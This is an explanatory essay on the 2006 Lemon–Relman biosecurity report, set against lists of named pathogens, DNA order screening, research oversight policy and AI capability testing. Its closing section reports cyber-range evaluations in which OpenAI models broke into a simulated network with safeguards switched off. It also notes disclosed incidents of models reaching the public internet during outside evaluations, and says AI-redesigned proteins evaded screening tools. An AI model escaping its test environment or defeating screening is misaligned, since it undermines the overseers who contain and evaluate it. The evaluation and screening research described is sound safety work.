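# The Lemon–Relman report on biosecurity as a model for capability-based AI governance

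## What the report was and what it recommended

*Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), known as the Lemon–Relman report after the committee's two chairs, examines how advances in biology could lead to new weapons and what governments and scientists might do about it. The report was published by the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science and medicine. The committee's central claim was that any list of dangerous microbes and toxins soon becomes outdated, because the tools of biology keep making new dangers possible. It asked officials to look at the properties that make an agent dangerous, and to have experts continually reassess the technologies that can create or change those properties.

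The claim bears on artificial intelligence because a rule can either name the things it covers or describe what they can do. Capability-based AI governance takes the second approach, so a developer's duties depend on what an AI model can do, whatever its name and whoever made it. The committee was not considering such rules in 2006, so any lesson for them rests on an analogy that needs testing. Biology at least provides a detailed example of a rule that names what it covers.

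### Anthrax and the select agent rules

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail. Research priorities then settled almost entirely on the familiar agents of past weapons programs. In the preface to its report, the National Academies committee suggested that the use of anthrax, a classic choice for germ warfare, had shaped this response. The committee called the focus "dangerously narrow", while granting that nobody could safely ignore anthrax or smallpox.

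Many of the familiar agents were already on the US government's list of select agents, the microbes and toxins whose possession, use and transfer it controls by name. The list goes back to the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, under which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, required laboratories to register before shipping such agents to one another. Laboratories that only kept stocks did not have to register. After the anthrax letters, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Response Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession and barred certain "restricted persons" from listed agents. They also made it a crime to knowingly hold any biological agent, listed or not, in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify.

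But the detailed duties followed the list. An interim rule published in the Federal Register (2002), the government's daily journal of regulations, took effect in February 2003. The departments of health and agriculture replaced it with *Final Rules* that took effect on April 18, 2005.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) shows what this meant for a laboratory around the time of the report. The laboratory needed a certificate of registration, which lasted at most three years and covered only one location and specific agents and activities. It had to appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules. Nobody could have access to an agent until the Attorney General had run a security risk assessment on them and federal officials had approved them. The laboratory had to write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and test them with drills at least once a year.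 Its inventory had to show the building, room and freezer where it stored each agent, and who took the agent out and put it back. Transfers generally needed advance approval and a recipient registered for that agent. Inspectors could arrive without warning. The laboratory had to report any theft or loss immediately, even if the missing material later turned up.

These duties applied only to agents and toxins on a list of 41 entries, 21 chosen for the threat to human health and 20 for the threat to both people and animals. The Department of Agriculture kept further lists of its own. The list also covered genetically modified forms of a listed agent and genetic material that can produce a listed virus. The rules exempted small amounts of toxin, so a researcher could hold up to 100 milligrams of ricin without coming under them. A laboratory working with something new and unlisted had none of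 these duties, however dangerous the material was. The basic design has lasted, and the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still requires registration, a Responsible Official and security risk assessments.

Many scientists and universities protested when the interim rule appeared. They called parts of it ambiguous and expensive, and doubted that it did much to protect the public, because some of the agents occur in nature. The committee also thought many features of the two laws were unlikely to keep select agents away from would-be terrorists, and worried that they would discourage good researchers from working in the field.

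### The committee and its charge

The committee had nineteen members. Stanley Lemon, a virologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, worked on hepatitis viruses. David Relman, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, used genomic methods to find previously unrecognized pathogens. The National Academies also chose members from well outside microbiology, including the physicist Freeman Dyson; Joshua Epstein, a modeler who had simulated smallpox epidemics and civil violence; and Randall Murch, a former FBI agent who had created the bureau's forensic program for weapons of mass destruction. Some members came from Britain, Canada and India, and the group held a workshop in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in September 2004 to hear views of the technology from outside the United States.

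Six federal bodies paid for the study. Three were health agencies: the CDC, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and the Food and Drug Administration. The other three were the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Intelligence Technology Innovation Center. The study criticized a list that the CDC itself administered.

The committee's charge had four parts:

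- to examine where research in public health, biology, medicine and materials science was heading, so far as it might contribute to "next generation" biological agents;
- to evaluate how hostile users could exploit advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology, including several technologies in combination;
- to identify the capabilities that would let individuals, organizations or countries acquire and master these technologies, for good or ill;
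- to recommend the knowledge and tools that security agencies, scientists and public health officials would need in order to anticipate, prevent and respond to the dangers.

In the report, "capabilities" refers to what people and states can do, while in AI governance the word usually refers to what a model can do. The difference matters for anyone applying the report's reasoning to AI.

The charge also asked members to look five to ten years ahead, because the worry was that research already under way could lead to a new generation of weapons. Members found even that span too long for forecasting. RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, and synthetic biology, the design of new genetic circuits, had both come to prominence while they were at work. So they refused to write a ranked list of future threats, though they knew many readers wanted one. They wrote that the useful life of such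 a list would be "measured in months, not years", and they expected their own text to be partly out of date by 2007. Instead, they offered a way of sorting technologies by purpose, such as designing a particular molecule or improving how a substance reaches its target, so that analysts could classify inventions that did not yet exist.

The National Academies committee used "dual-use" for anything that people can turn to either peaceful or harmful ends; defense officials often use the word more narrowly, for civilian technology with a military application. "Biosecurity" commonly means measures against the theft or misuse of organisms, materials, tools and knowledge from the life sciences, but the committee also applied it to natural outbreaks of new diseases. An "enabling technology" is a tool or method, such as DNA synthesis, that makes many different results possible, good or bad. The committee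 called the whole range of possible biological threats the "threat spectrum", whether or not those threats appear on a list.

The Lemon–Relman report is easy to confuse with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which the National Academies published in 2004 and which most people call the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink. Fink's committee dealt mainly with the United States. It asked how the country should oversee biotechnology research and the flow of knowledge from it, identified seven types of "experiments of concern", and proposed a national advisory board on biosecurity, which the government then set up. Lemon and Relman's committee took a global view and asked how advancing technology would change the threats themselves. The virologist C. J. Peters sat on both committees, and Fink reviewed the 2006 report in draft. Both committees reached much the same conclusion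 that controls on biological information would do more harm than good.

### The five recommendations

The National Academies committee first endorsed policies that keep the exchange of information in the life sciences as free as possible, arguing that secrecy would hamper defenders more than attackers. It asked the government to keep following National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. The directive leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted unless national security requires classification, and agencies must consider classification before they award a grant. The committee accepted that rare exceptions might exist, such as a detailed recipe for making and delivering a weapon, but admitted that it had tried to define them "without much success". It also wanted foreign scientists to keep coming to the United States. Security checks on visa applicants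 had taken 67 days on average in the spring of 2003, but the reported figure had fallen to 15 days by November 2004.

The second recommendation was to take a broader view of the threat spectrum. US biodefense programs had based their priorities partly on what states had tried to turn into weapons in the twentieth century. The committee wanted officials to consider what makes a pathogen or toxin dangerous and how new technology might alter those properties. It also wanted them to consider dangers other than germs, such as bioregulators, which are small molecules that can disrupt the immune, nervous or hormonal systems. The committee called for regular reassessment of scientific advances and independent peer review of the rules, including the PATRIOT Act.

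This part of the report comes closest to a capability-based rule, but it is still far from being one. The committee told officials and scientists what to look at. It did not draft a regulation placing duties on every laboratory that holds an agent with certain properties, or ask Congress to abolish the select agent list.

The third recommendation was to strengthen scientific expertise in the security agencies. The committee found that the agencies employed too few analysts with professional training in the life sciences, and that these analysts lost touch with their fields and changed posts too often to develop deep expertise. It proposed hiring researchers as they finished their doctoral or postdoctoral work, keeping them in the same posts, and sending them to scientific meetings and perhaps back to the laboratory on sabbatical. It also recommended a law creating an independent scientific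 advisory group for the intelligence community.

The committee's fourth recommendation was that scientists worldwide develop "a common culture of awareness and a shared sense of responsibility." The committee valued the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and it supported codes of ethics and conduct, though it conceded that little was known about whether such codes work. Its more unusual proposal was a reporting network modeled on ProMED-mail, an internet service that committee member Stephen Morse had helped to start. ProMED-mail circulates early reports of disease outbreaks and had carried some of the first news of SARS. Scientists would use the new network to report apparent misuse of biology, such as an attempt to breed a novel pathogen for no identifiable scientific or medical reason, and moderators would screen the posts for information that could help someone cause harm.

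The committee was counting on legitimate scientists to notice odd behavior nearby and, where necessary, alert the authorities. It did not expect a terrorist to fear the disapproval of colleagues. It also recognized that rivals might make false accusations and that witnesses might be too afraid of reprisal to come forward, and it mostly hoped that publicity would help with both problems.

The last recommendation was to strengthen public health, because the committee regarded the eventual misuse of some new biological technology as virtually inevitable. Responsibility was split, with one department looking for pathogens in the environment and another diagnosing disease in people. The committee asked for better coordination among federal, state and local agencies, earlier diagnosis, and incentives for companies to develop vaccines and drugs that work against broad classes of agents. It wanted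 environmental sensors installed only where solid evidence showed that they worked. In the preface, the members called the need for stronger public health the least novel of their findings and "the least likely to be heeded", even though the spending would be useful without an attack, since the same system has to deal with influenza and other natural epidemics.

### The web of protection

To explain how the five recommendations fit together, the committee compared them with fire prevention. Stationing a fire truck on every block would be far too expensive, so cities rely on building codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants, a reasonable number of trucks, and insurance for when all of these fail. Each measure is partial but covers some of what the others miss. The committee called its own combination of measures a "web of protection".

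The comparison explains why the committee accepted measures whose weaknesses it admitted. A code of conduct will not stop a determined attacker, but it may lead a careless colleague to ask for advice, and a good hospital system limits the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw. The comparison also shows how much weight to give the criticism of lists, since a broader view of threats was one of five strands and the committee expected the benefit to come from all of them together. It said that the full set of measures would probably reduce the risk but offered "no guarantee" against deliberate harm.

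## Why lists of named agents fall behind, and what could replace them

The 2006 report argues against lists in a few pages under its recommendation to take a broader view of the threat spectrum. The argument begins, "Lists are inherently problematic," and the National Academies committee then gives four reasons. First, officials had chosen their priority agents partly because of past weapons programs, so the choice reflected past threats. Second, new methods can create threats that aren't on any list. Third, those methods are spreading to laboratories around the world. Fourth, a list may give people a false sense of security about anything that is not on it.

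### The committee's cases

The claim about new methods has the best support. The committee thought that better ways of delivering a compound to its target had made bioregulators easier to misuse. Drug companies and government programs also find so many biologically active molecules every year that nobody could list them all, and many could pose a threat. RNA interference is even harder to list because it is a technique, and the lists cover only microbes and toxins.

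The committee also discussed rickettsial agents, a group of bacteria that live inside cells. Many were missing from the list, even though state weapons programs had used several of them and American doctors might not recognize the illness. The list did include the filoviruses, the family that contains Ebola, but the committee doubted that they belonged there because they are so dangerous and difficult to work with. This complaint is fair, but it concerns how officials filled in the list, and they could have addressed it by adding some names and dropping others. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge that lists copy old weapons programs, because the list left out agents that those programs had used.

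Another difficulty was that listing a virus did not settle which DNA clones of it the rules covered. Some viruses store their genes as RNA, and scientists can copy the whole genome into DNA and generate live virus from the copy. The select agent rules covered genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but the committee found the status of a clone that was not obviously infectious "poorly defined" and saw a potential loophole.

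The worldwide spread of biotechnology weakens any national rule, with or without a list. An American regulation that described dangerous properties would have no more force in a foreign laboratory than one that named microbes. The spread also weakens one reason for using lists. The committee accepted that listed agents might be the most accessible to an attacker without much skill, but it expected this to change as advanced methods reached more people.

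The committee claimed only that a list "may" create a false sense of security. Research priorities narrowed after the anthrax letters, which is consistent with this claim, but the letters might have caused the same narrowing without a list.

The committee thought lists were necessary because agencies with limited money have to set priorities. It suggested that agencies might need separate lists for research, disease surveillance, countermeasure development and intelligence work. It accepted such lists on the condition that, once agreed, they did not slow the search for new threats.

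### Scope by name, by property and by purpose

Suppose a laboratory makes a previously unknown virus. A list of named agents would not include it, so an inspector enforcing the list would have no grounds to act. A property-based control covers any agent with certain dangerous properties, so the inspector would have to find out whether the virus spreads easily or causes severe disease, which may require experiments that are themselves dangerous. Under a purpose-based control, the inspector would ask why the laboratory has the virus.

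Lemon and Relman's committee wanted officials to pay attention to the properties of agents. For research projects, it thought "functional" criteria deserved further study, such as whether the work deliberately seeks to exploit a critical weakness in public health. The general idea dates back at least to 1948, when, according to a United Nations note on the biological weapons treaty, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

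The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose. Its members may not hold biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies. This is a general-purpose criterion, a treaty rule that covers every agent unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) observes that the convention has never tried to list agents. Members therefore did not have to amend the treaty to cover organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972.

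Such a rule is hard to enforce because someone has to establish the purpose. The convention set up no body to act against violators, and the Soviet Union continued a secret weapons program long after 1972. A 1990 U.S. law followed the treaty's approach, so prosecutors had to prove that a person's intentions were not peaceful. In 1995, an alleged white supremacist illegally obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria. Prosecutors charged the buyer with mail fraud because having the vials was not a crime. The case helped persuade Congress to pass the 1996 act that led to the select agent list, a list of named agents.

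The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines an open-ended ban with lists of named chemicals. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, explains that any chemical someone intends as a weapon counts as one, listed or not. But inspectors need something definite to look for, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, negotiators chose the listed chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial uses. Plants that handle scheduled chemicals are subject to verification, as are some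 that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

A gap in the schedules therefore makes inspection harder but does not make a new nerve agent legal. American law on biological agents has been similar since 2001, when it became an offense to hold any agent without a peaceful justification, in addition to the duties that apply to listed agents. A laboratory working with an unlisted agent is exempt from registration, inventories and background checks, but it still may not build a weapon. This somewhat weakens the 2006 argument, which works better against using a list to decide where to look for danger than against using one to decide who must follow security rules.

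### Whether a list can make people less safe

In 2010, Relman and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, argued that the select agent list might leave society more vulnerable to both attack and natural epidemics, because it obstructs the research that produces vaccines and treatments.

Casadevall and Relman's most specific evidence came from anthrax. The bacterium needs both its toxins and its outer capsule to cause severe disease. Researchers can study the toxins in an unlisted, weakened strain that has no capsule, but at the time every strain with a capsule was listed. Casadevall and Relman searched a database of medical papers and found 1,049 entries on the toxin and 171 on the capsule. They blamed the rules for what they called a tenfold gap, although their own counts give a ratio of about six to one. The comparison is suggestive at best, because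 they did not check whether the gap predated the rules. They also mentioned that anthrax toxins have uses in treating cancer, which would attract researchers anyway.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues provided better evidence of a burden, which the National Academies committee quoted in 2010. They found that research on select agents had become roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per million dollars of funding. Casadevall and Relman also cited anecdotal reports that laboratories had destroyed collections of microbes when the rules came in, because unregistered laboratories had to destroy or transfer their samples. They pointed out that scientists had contained SARS in 2003 by sharing samples quickly across borders, and wondered whether this would have been possible if the SARS virus had been on the list.

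The rules therefore probably slowed useful work. But nobody had measured how many attackers they stopped, so the evidence doesn't show that they reduced safety overall. Casadevall and Relman conceded that lists can help where an agent is hard to find in nature, as with smallpox or Ebola. They proposed keeping the list but cutting it to a handful of the worst agents, exempting more weakened strains, and publishing the reasons for each entry.

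One of their points is also a problem for the 2006 report. Lemon and Relman's committee had told officials to consider the "intrinsic properties" of pathogens, but a microbe's danger also depends on how immune people are to it. When nearly everyone was vaccinated against smallpox, the virus would have made a poor weapon. Poliovirus was not on the list in 2010, yet it could become a greater threat if countries eradicate polio and stop vaccinating. A property-based control would also have to track changes in human immunity, which laboratory inspections cannot detect.

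### The case for keeping the names

Meanwhile, a National Academies committee had been studying whether a property-based rule was possible. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which Fink's committee had proposed, asked for experts to examine whether regulators could replace the list with properties predicted from an organism's genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned the study. The study's thirteen-member committee, led by James LeDuc of the University of Texas Medical Branch, consulted both Relman and Casadevall, according to its slides, *Sequence-Based Classification for Select Agents*.

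The committee concluded that nobody could make such predictions, then or in the foreseeable future. *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, the last chapter of the National Academies' report, ranks predictions by difficulty. The easiest is what a single protein does, followed by what a group of proteins does together, how a whole organism behaves in controlled conditions, and finally how two organisms interact in their natural environment. Whether a microbe causes disease and spreads depends on that last interaction. The committee wrote that by the time biologists could read this from a genome, they would probably also have developed an HIV vaccine and cured the common cold. Some grounds for listing an agent, such as public fear or economic damage, are not in the genome.

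Criminal law made the problem worse. Breaking the select agent rules can mean up to ten years in prison, so scientists must be able to tell in advance what the rules cover, and a rough estimate of risk is not enough for that. Congress had already caused this kind of confusion by making it a crime to possess material that shares 85 percent of the smallpox virus's genetic sequence. It was unclear whether this meant a fragment covering 85 percent of the genome or a whole genome that was 85 percent identical. The second reading could have criminalized work with vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The Department of Justice explained in 2008 that the law applied only to viruses that cause smallpox, but this left open how to recognize such a virus from its sequence.

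LeDuc's committee also thought names suited the job. When one registered laboratory sends a culture to another, the culture keeps its name and legal status, and officials can trace who has had it. The committee called the rules "appropriately backwards-looking" because it thought a new danger would most likely appear first as a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, after which scientists could study it and officials could add it to the list.

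The two committees differed partly because Lemon and Relman's asked what officials should worry about, while LeDuc's asked whom the government could fairly prosecute. But they also disagreed about the threat. LeDuc's committee, in 2010, considered an entirely novel synthetic weapon implausible, because people who cannot predict what a genome will do cannot design one to order. It also warned in its slides that accurate prediction would help someone design a weapon, so the knowledge that would make a property-based rule workable would also increase the danger.

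It offered a compromise in two parts:

- Regulators would draw a clearer boundary around each name on the list. Experts would set out which genes must be present, and how similar they must be to known examples, for a sequence to count as that agent. A company making DNA to order could then tell whether the rules covered a particular order, without anyone predicting whether the result would cause disease.
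- A separate "yellow flag" system would deal with suspicious sequences that fell outside the boundary. Scientists would record them in a shared database along with the evidence for concern. If an order matched a flagged sequence, the company would contact the customer and ask for any results that bore on the danger. Expert groups would review the evidence and could clear the sequence, ask for more study, or suggest that officials consider it for the list.

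A flag could be used even in cases of doubt, because it would carry no penalty and would not block access. The committee firmly recommended only that regulators define the boundaries clearly. It presented the flags as an idea to consider, and admitted that it had not carefully examined the cost of either system or the effect on research. It agreed with Casadevall and Relman that a list of more than 80 agents was too long to focus attention on the most dangerous ones. In July 2010, while the committee was finishing its work, the White House ordered officials to rank the listed agents by risk and consider removing some.

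### DNA orders and AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order have since provided a practical test of both positions. Many of them screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so they rely on resemblance to things that already have names. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then checked whether the companies' screening tools would detect the new versions. The tools could not do so reliably, but the team developed updates that greatly improved detection. The trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught about 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

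A protein may keep its harmful function while its sequence changes enough for sequence comparison to miss it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces this and other screening failures to reliance on similarity when the real concern is function. This supports the 2006 committee's suspicion of lists of named agents.

But the study also gives LeDuc's committee some support. Every redesigned protein started from a known hazard, and the team fixed much of the problem by extending detection to more variants of known hazards, which is close to what the committee had proposed. The results were also computer predictions, so it is unclear how well the proteins would have worked. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the greater challenge would be predicting which proteins might become a concern. A protein that wasn't derived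 from a dangerous one would be a much harder test of the 2010 position.

AI has weakened the 2010 finding on prediction, mostly on the lower steps of the ladder. In 2010, LeDuc's committee knew of only a few modest successes in designing single proteins from scratch. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that produce working enzymes very unlike natural ones, and report that Anthropic's model Claude designed proteins that bound to chosen targets in laboratory tests. Researchers have also used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, using a known phage as the template, and sixteen of them were viable. The committee had called the design of entire genomes from scratch science fiction. The bacteriophage genomes relied on a template, but they come closer to design from scratch than the committee expected.

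The top step still holds, because no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues stress that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen also has to multiply in a suitable host, spread and get past the immune system. A legislator who wanted to define a crime by what a genome is predicted to do would face much the same objection as in 2010. The committee's reassurance about new weapons is less convincing now, because it depended on biologists being poor at design.

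The US government's new DNA screening policy covers only federally funded science. Congress would have to act to cover other customers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

### Research oversight since 2012

Rules for funding research have moved further from lists of named agents than the select agent rules have. The government's 2012 policy on dual-use research applied only to experiments that involved one of fifteen named agents and could produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. It did not cover dangerous experiments on other agents. A 2024 policy widened the range of agents and added a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not they were listed by name. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions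 Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how universities had prepared to follow it from May 6, 2025. That same month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for a replacement for the 2024 policy. Reason (2025) reported that September that the White House had missed its deadline.

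On July 28, 2026, the U.S. government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which defines banned work by whether it makes an agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. The seven banned kinds of work include making a pathogen spread more easily and reviving an extinct one. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach centered on the consequences of research.

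This is close to what the 2006 committee meant by functional criteria, and scientists' objections to it are much like those LeDuc's committee raised in 2010. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported some of their reactions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter controls, thought the policy so uncertain in practice that it could prove either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall saw it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still suspended, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

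The policy's penalties are lighter than those in the select agent rules. A scientist who breaks it can lose federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years, but does not face prison under it. This makes a vague boundary easier to justify, though researchers still have to judge whether a proposed experiment might fall within the ban before they apply for money. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance on how to apply it.

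## Keeping watch on a changing technology

A rule against dangerous research works only if someone notices which research has become dangerous. The 2006 National Academies committee wanted experts to keep watching for such research, with or without a list. It refused to rank future threats, so it gave analysts a way to sort new technologies instead.

### Four groups of technologies

The committee sorted technologies by what their users are trying to do:

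- Acquiring diversity: researchers collect or create large numbers of new molecules or organisms and see which are useful. A drug company does this when it tests thousands of compounds from soil bacteria in search of an antibiotic.
- Directed design: researchers decide in advance what they want and then build it, such as a drug shaped to block one enzyme of a virus.
- Understanding and manipulating living systems: researchers study how genes and cells work together so that they can change what happens, for example by silencing a gene that causes a disease.
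- Production, delivery and packaging: researchers make a biological material in quantity or get it to where it is needed. The committee mentioned plants that produce vaccines cheaply.

This scheme should outlast a list of techniques because people's aims change more slowly than their methods. The committee argued that the technologies in a group share purposes, underlying ideas and technical platforms, so an analyst can compare a new technology with older ones in its group. CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012, fits the third group without any change to the scheme, whereas a 2006 list of worrying techniques would have omitted it.

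The scheme also draws attention to combinations across groups. A molecule from the first group may pose little danger until someone working in the fourth finds a better way to deliver it, as the committee worried would happen with bioregulators.

But the groups are so broad that almost everything in modern biology fits into one of them, including much harmless work. An analyst who sorts a technology into a group learns what it is for, but not how worried to be. Judging that requires someone who understands the laboratory work and has access to what intelligence agencies know about possible attackers.

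### The advisory group

The committee therefore proposed an independent scientific advisory group for the intelligence agencies. Congress would create the group by statute and give it separate funding and staff, which would protect it from short-term budget cuts. The committee favored having it report to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, so that it would not serve just one.

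Members could start their own studies as well as answer requests. They would check the agencies' technical assessments, advise on what information to collect, and sometimes examine incoming intelligence before analysts had summarized it. A small core of experts would meet regularly and call on a larger pool of specialists. The group would produce both open and classified reports.

Two existing bodies looked like candidates for the job. The Defense Intelligence Agency had set up Red Team Bio-Chem 2020 in 1998 to study technologies that states or terrorists could use in biological or chemical weapons. Its scientists and intelligence analysts met three or four times a year, and the National Academies committee praised their close relationships. But Bio-Chem 2020 answered mainly to the Defense Department, and the agency's director could end it at any time. It had too few outside experts to cover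 some important fields. It also worked at no higher than the "secret" classification level and did not analyze primary intelligence sources.

The other candidate was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which Fink's committee had proposed. The government had set it up as an ordinary federal advisory committee, with no independent budget or power to hire, and could dissolve it at any time. Its task was to advise on the oversight of biological research, and Lemon and Relman's committee expected this to use up all its resources. Officials could have rewritten either body's charter, but the committee thought the changes would be so great that they would amount to creating a new body. It accepted that its proposed advisory group might replace Bio-Chem 2020, but wanted the NSABB to continue.

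The more secret material the advisers see, the less they can publish. The committee still asked the group to share its work with scientists and public health officials "to the maximum degree possible", and did not explain who would decide what was possible.

### A network compared to an immune system

The advisory group would serve only one government, but the science was spreading around the world. The committee saw no way to regulate dual-use biology globally from the top down, so it also proposed a worldwide network of scientists who would watch for misuse in their own fields. It compared the network to the mammalian immune system, in which cells throughout the body recognize, respond to and remember invaders without central direction.

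In some cases, a scientist who saw a colleague drifting into risky work might talk to the colleague instead of going to the authorities. The reporting service modeled on ProMED-mail would link these observers and keep a shared record of what they had seen.

It would also help with accidents. In one experiment supported by the Australian government, researchers altered the mousepox virus to improve responses to a vaccine and got a very different result from the one they expected. The committee did not see this as evidence of bad intent, but it wanted other scientists to hear about such hazards quickly.

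The committee meant the comparison with the immune system only as an illustration, but it also points to a risk. Scientists could turn on innocent colleagues, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body it should protect. The committee acknowledged "a thin line between vigilance and vigilantism" and wanted the profession to censure frivolous accusations. It also expected security agencies in several countries to monitor the network, some perhaps for bad reasons. Such monitoring could discourage honest scientists from using the network.

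### What the government set up

The US government did create a group of outside biologists to advise the intelligence agencies. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had recommended such a group, to be called the Biological Sciences Advisory Group, in March 2005, and Lemon and Relman's committee endorsed that recommendation in its 2006 report.

The result was the Biological Sciences Experts Group, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence established around 2006. Most public information about it comes from Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists. His *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (2010) describes an internal concept paper that planned for 12 members from outside government, supported by a larger network of experts. The National Counterproliferation Center,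 part of the Director's office, managed the group, and a steering committee of agency representatives oversaw it.

This resembles the 2006 proposal in some ways. The group served the intelligence agencies as a whole and had a small core and a wider pool of specialists. Its members could help agencies design experiments, plan how to collect information and interpret results.

The concept paper barred the experts group from producing its own intelligence analysis. Lemon and Relman's committee had wanted advisers who could choose a subject, study it and tell the government that its assessment was wrong. The experts group could give technical help but had no comparable right to publish a dissenting view. The steering committee also gave the agencies a say over the people who were supposed to check their work.

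Nobody outside government could judge how well the arrangement worked. Members' names were secret unless they chose to reveal them. According to Aftergood's *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile* (2010), in August 2010 the Director's office answered a freedom of information request by refusing to disclose anything the group had done or achieved. Aftergood could not find out how active the group had been. Its advice may have been excellent, but it could not inform the scientists and public health officials the 2006 committee had wanted to reach.

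### The problem of hands-on skill

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons programs, object to judging threats by watching technologies. An analyst who learns that a method exists, or has become cheaper, can easily conclude that attackers will soon use it. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argue that this conclusion overstates the threat because it leaves out the people who have to do the work.

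Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A weapons program also needs managers who can keep specialists working together and learning from one another. Secrecy makes that harder, as it did in the huge Soviet program. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 failed.

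The best reply is that a good watch would account for the skill a procedure requires. The 2006 committee wanted the agencies' new recruits to have "hands-on experience" of research. Someone who has spent a year failing at a procedure can tell an analyst how hard it is. The committee also wanted its advisory group to give the agencies an outside "reality check", which could lower an estimate of a threat as well as raise it. The presidential commission of 2005 had investigated why the agencies made one such overestimate, their false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

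Skill barriers can also fall. Sequencing a gene once took a trained scientist months, and now a commercial service does it in a day or so. Someone has to notice when an attacker can pay for a step that used to require skill.

This reply deals with laboratory skill better than with organization. The committee wanted an advisory group of experts in the life sciences and related technologies, who know whether a method works but may know little about why well-funded weapons programs fail. A group that took the objection seriously would also include people who had studied those programs.

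### Testing AI models for the British government

With AI, testers can avoid part of this problem by giving a model a whole task and seeing whether it succeeds. Their main difficulty is access, because a few companies control the most capable models and hold most of the evidence about them, whereas biological methods are spread across thousands of laboratories and a large open literature. The committee's criteria for an advisory group are therefore useful for judging AI testers, especially on who grants them access, who pays them and what they can publish.

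The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. An earlier AISI range had a deliberate weakness for models to find, and a model first completed it in April 2026. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planned way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

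| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) gives these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* and also reports that the range took five months to build. Henry de Zoete, the head of the institute, said staff had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". The test lost much of its value for measuring the strongest models the first time AISI used it, so tests of AI can go out of date as quickly as the lists that the 2006 committee distrusted.

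The test shows a large change in ability between successive models from one company, which is the kind of change the committee wanted experts to catch early. It does not show that the public versions of these models could carry out the same attack on a real company, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

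OpenAI granted the access, including to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had not yet released. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do, so this was roughly equivalent to letting advisers see raw intelligence. Such testing also carries risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations. In AISI's case, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

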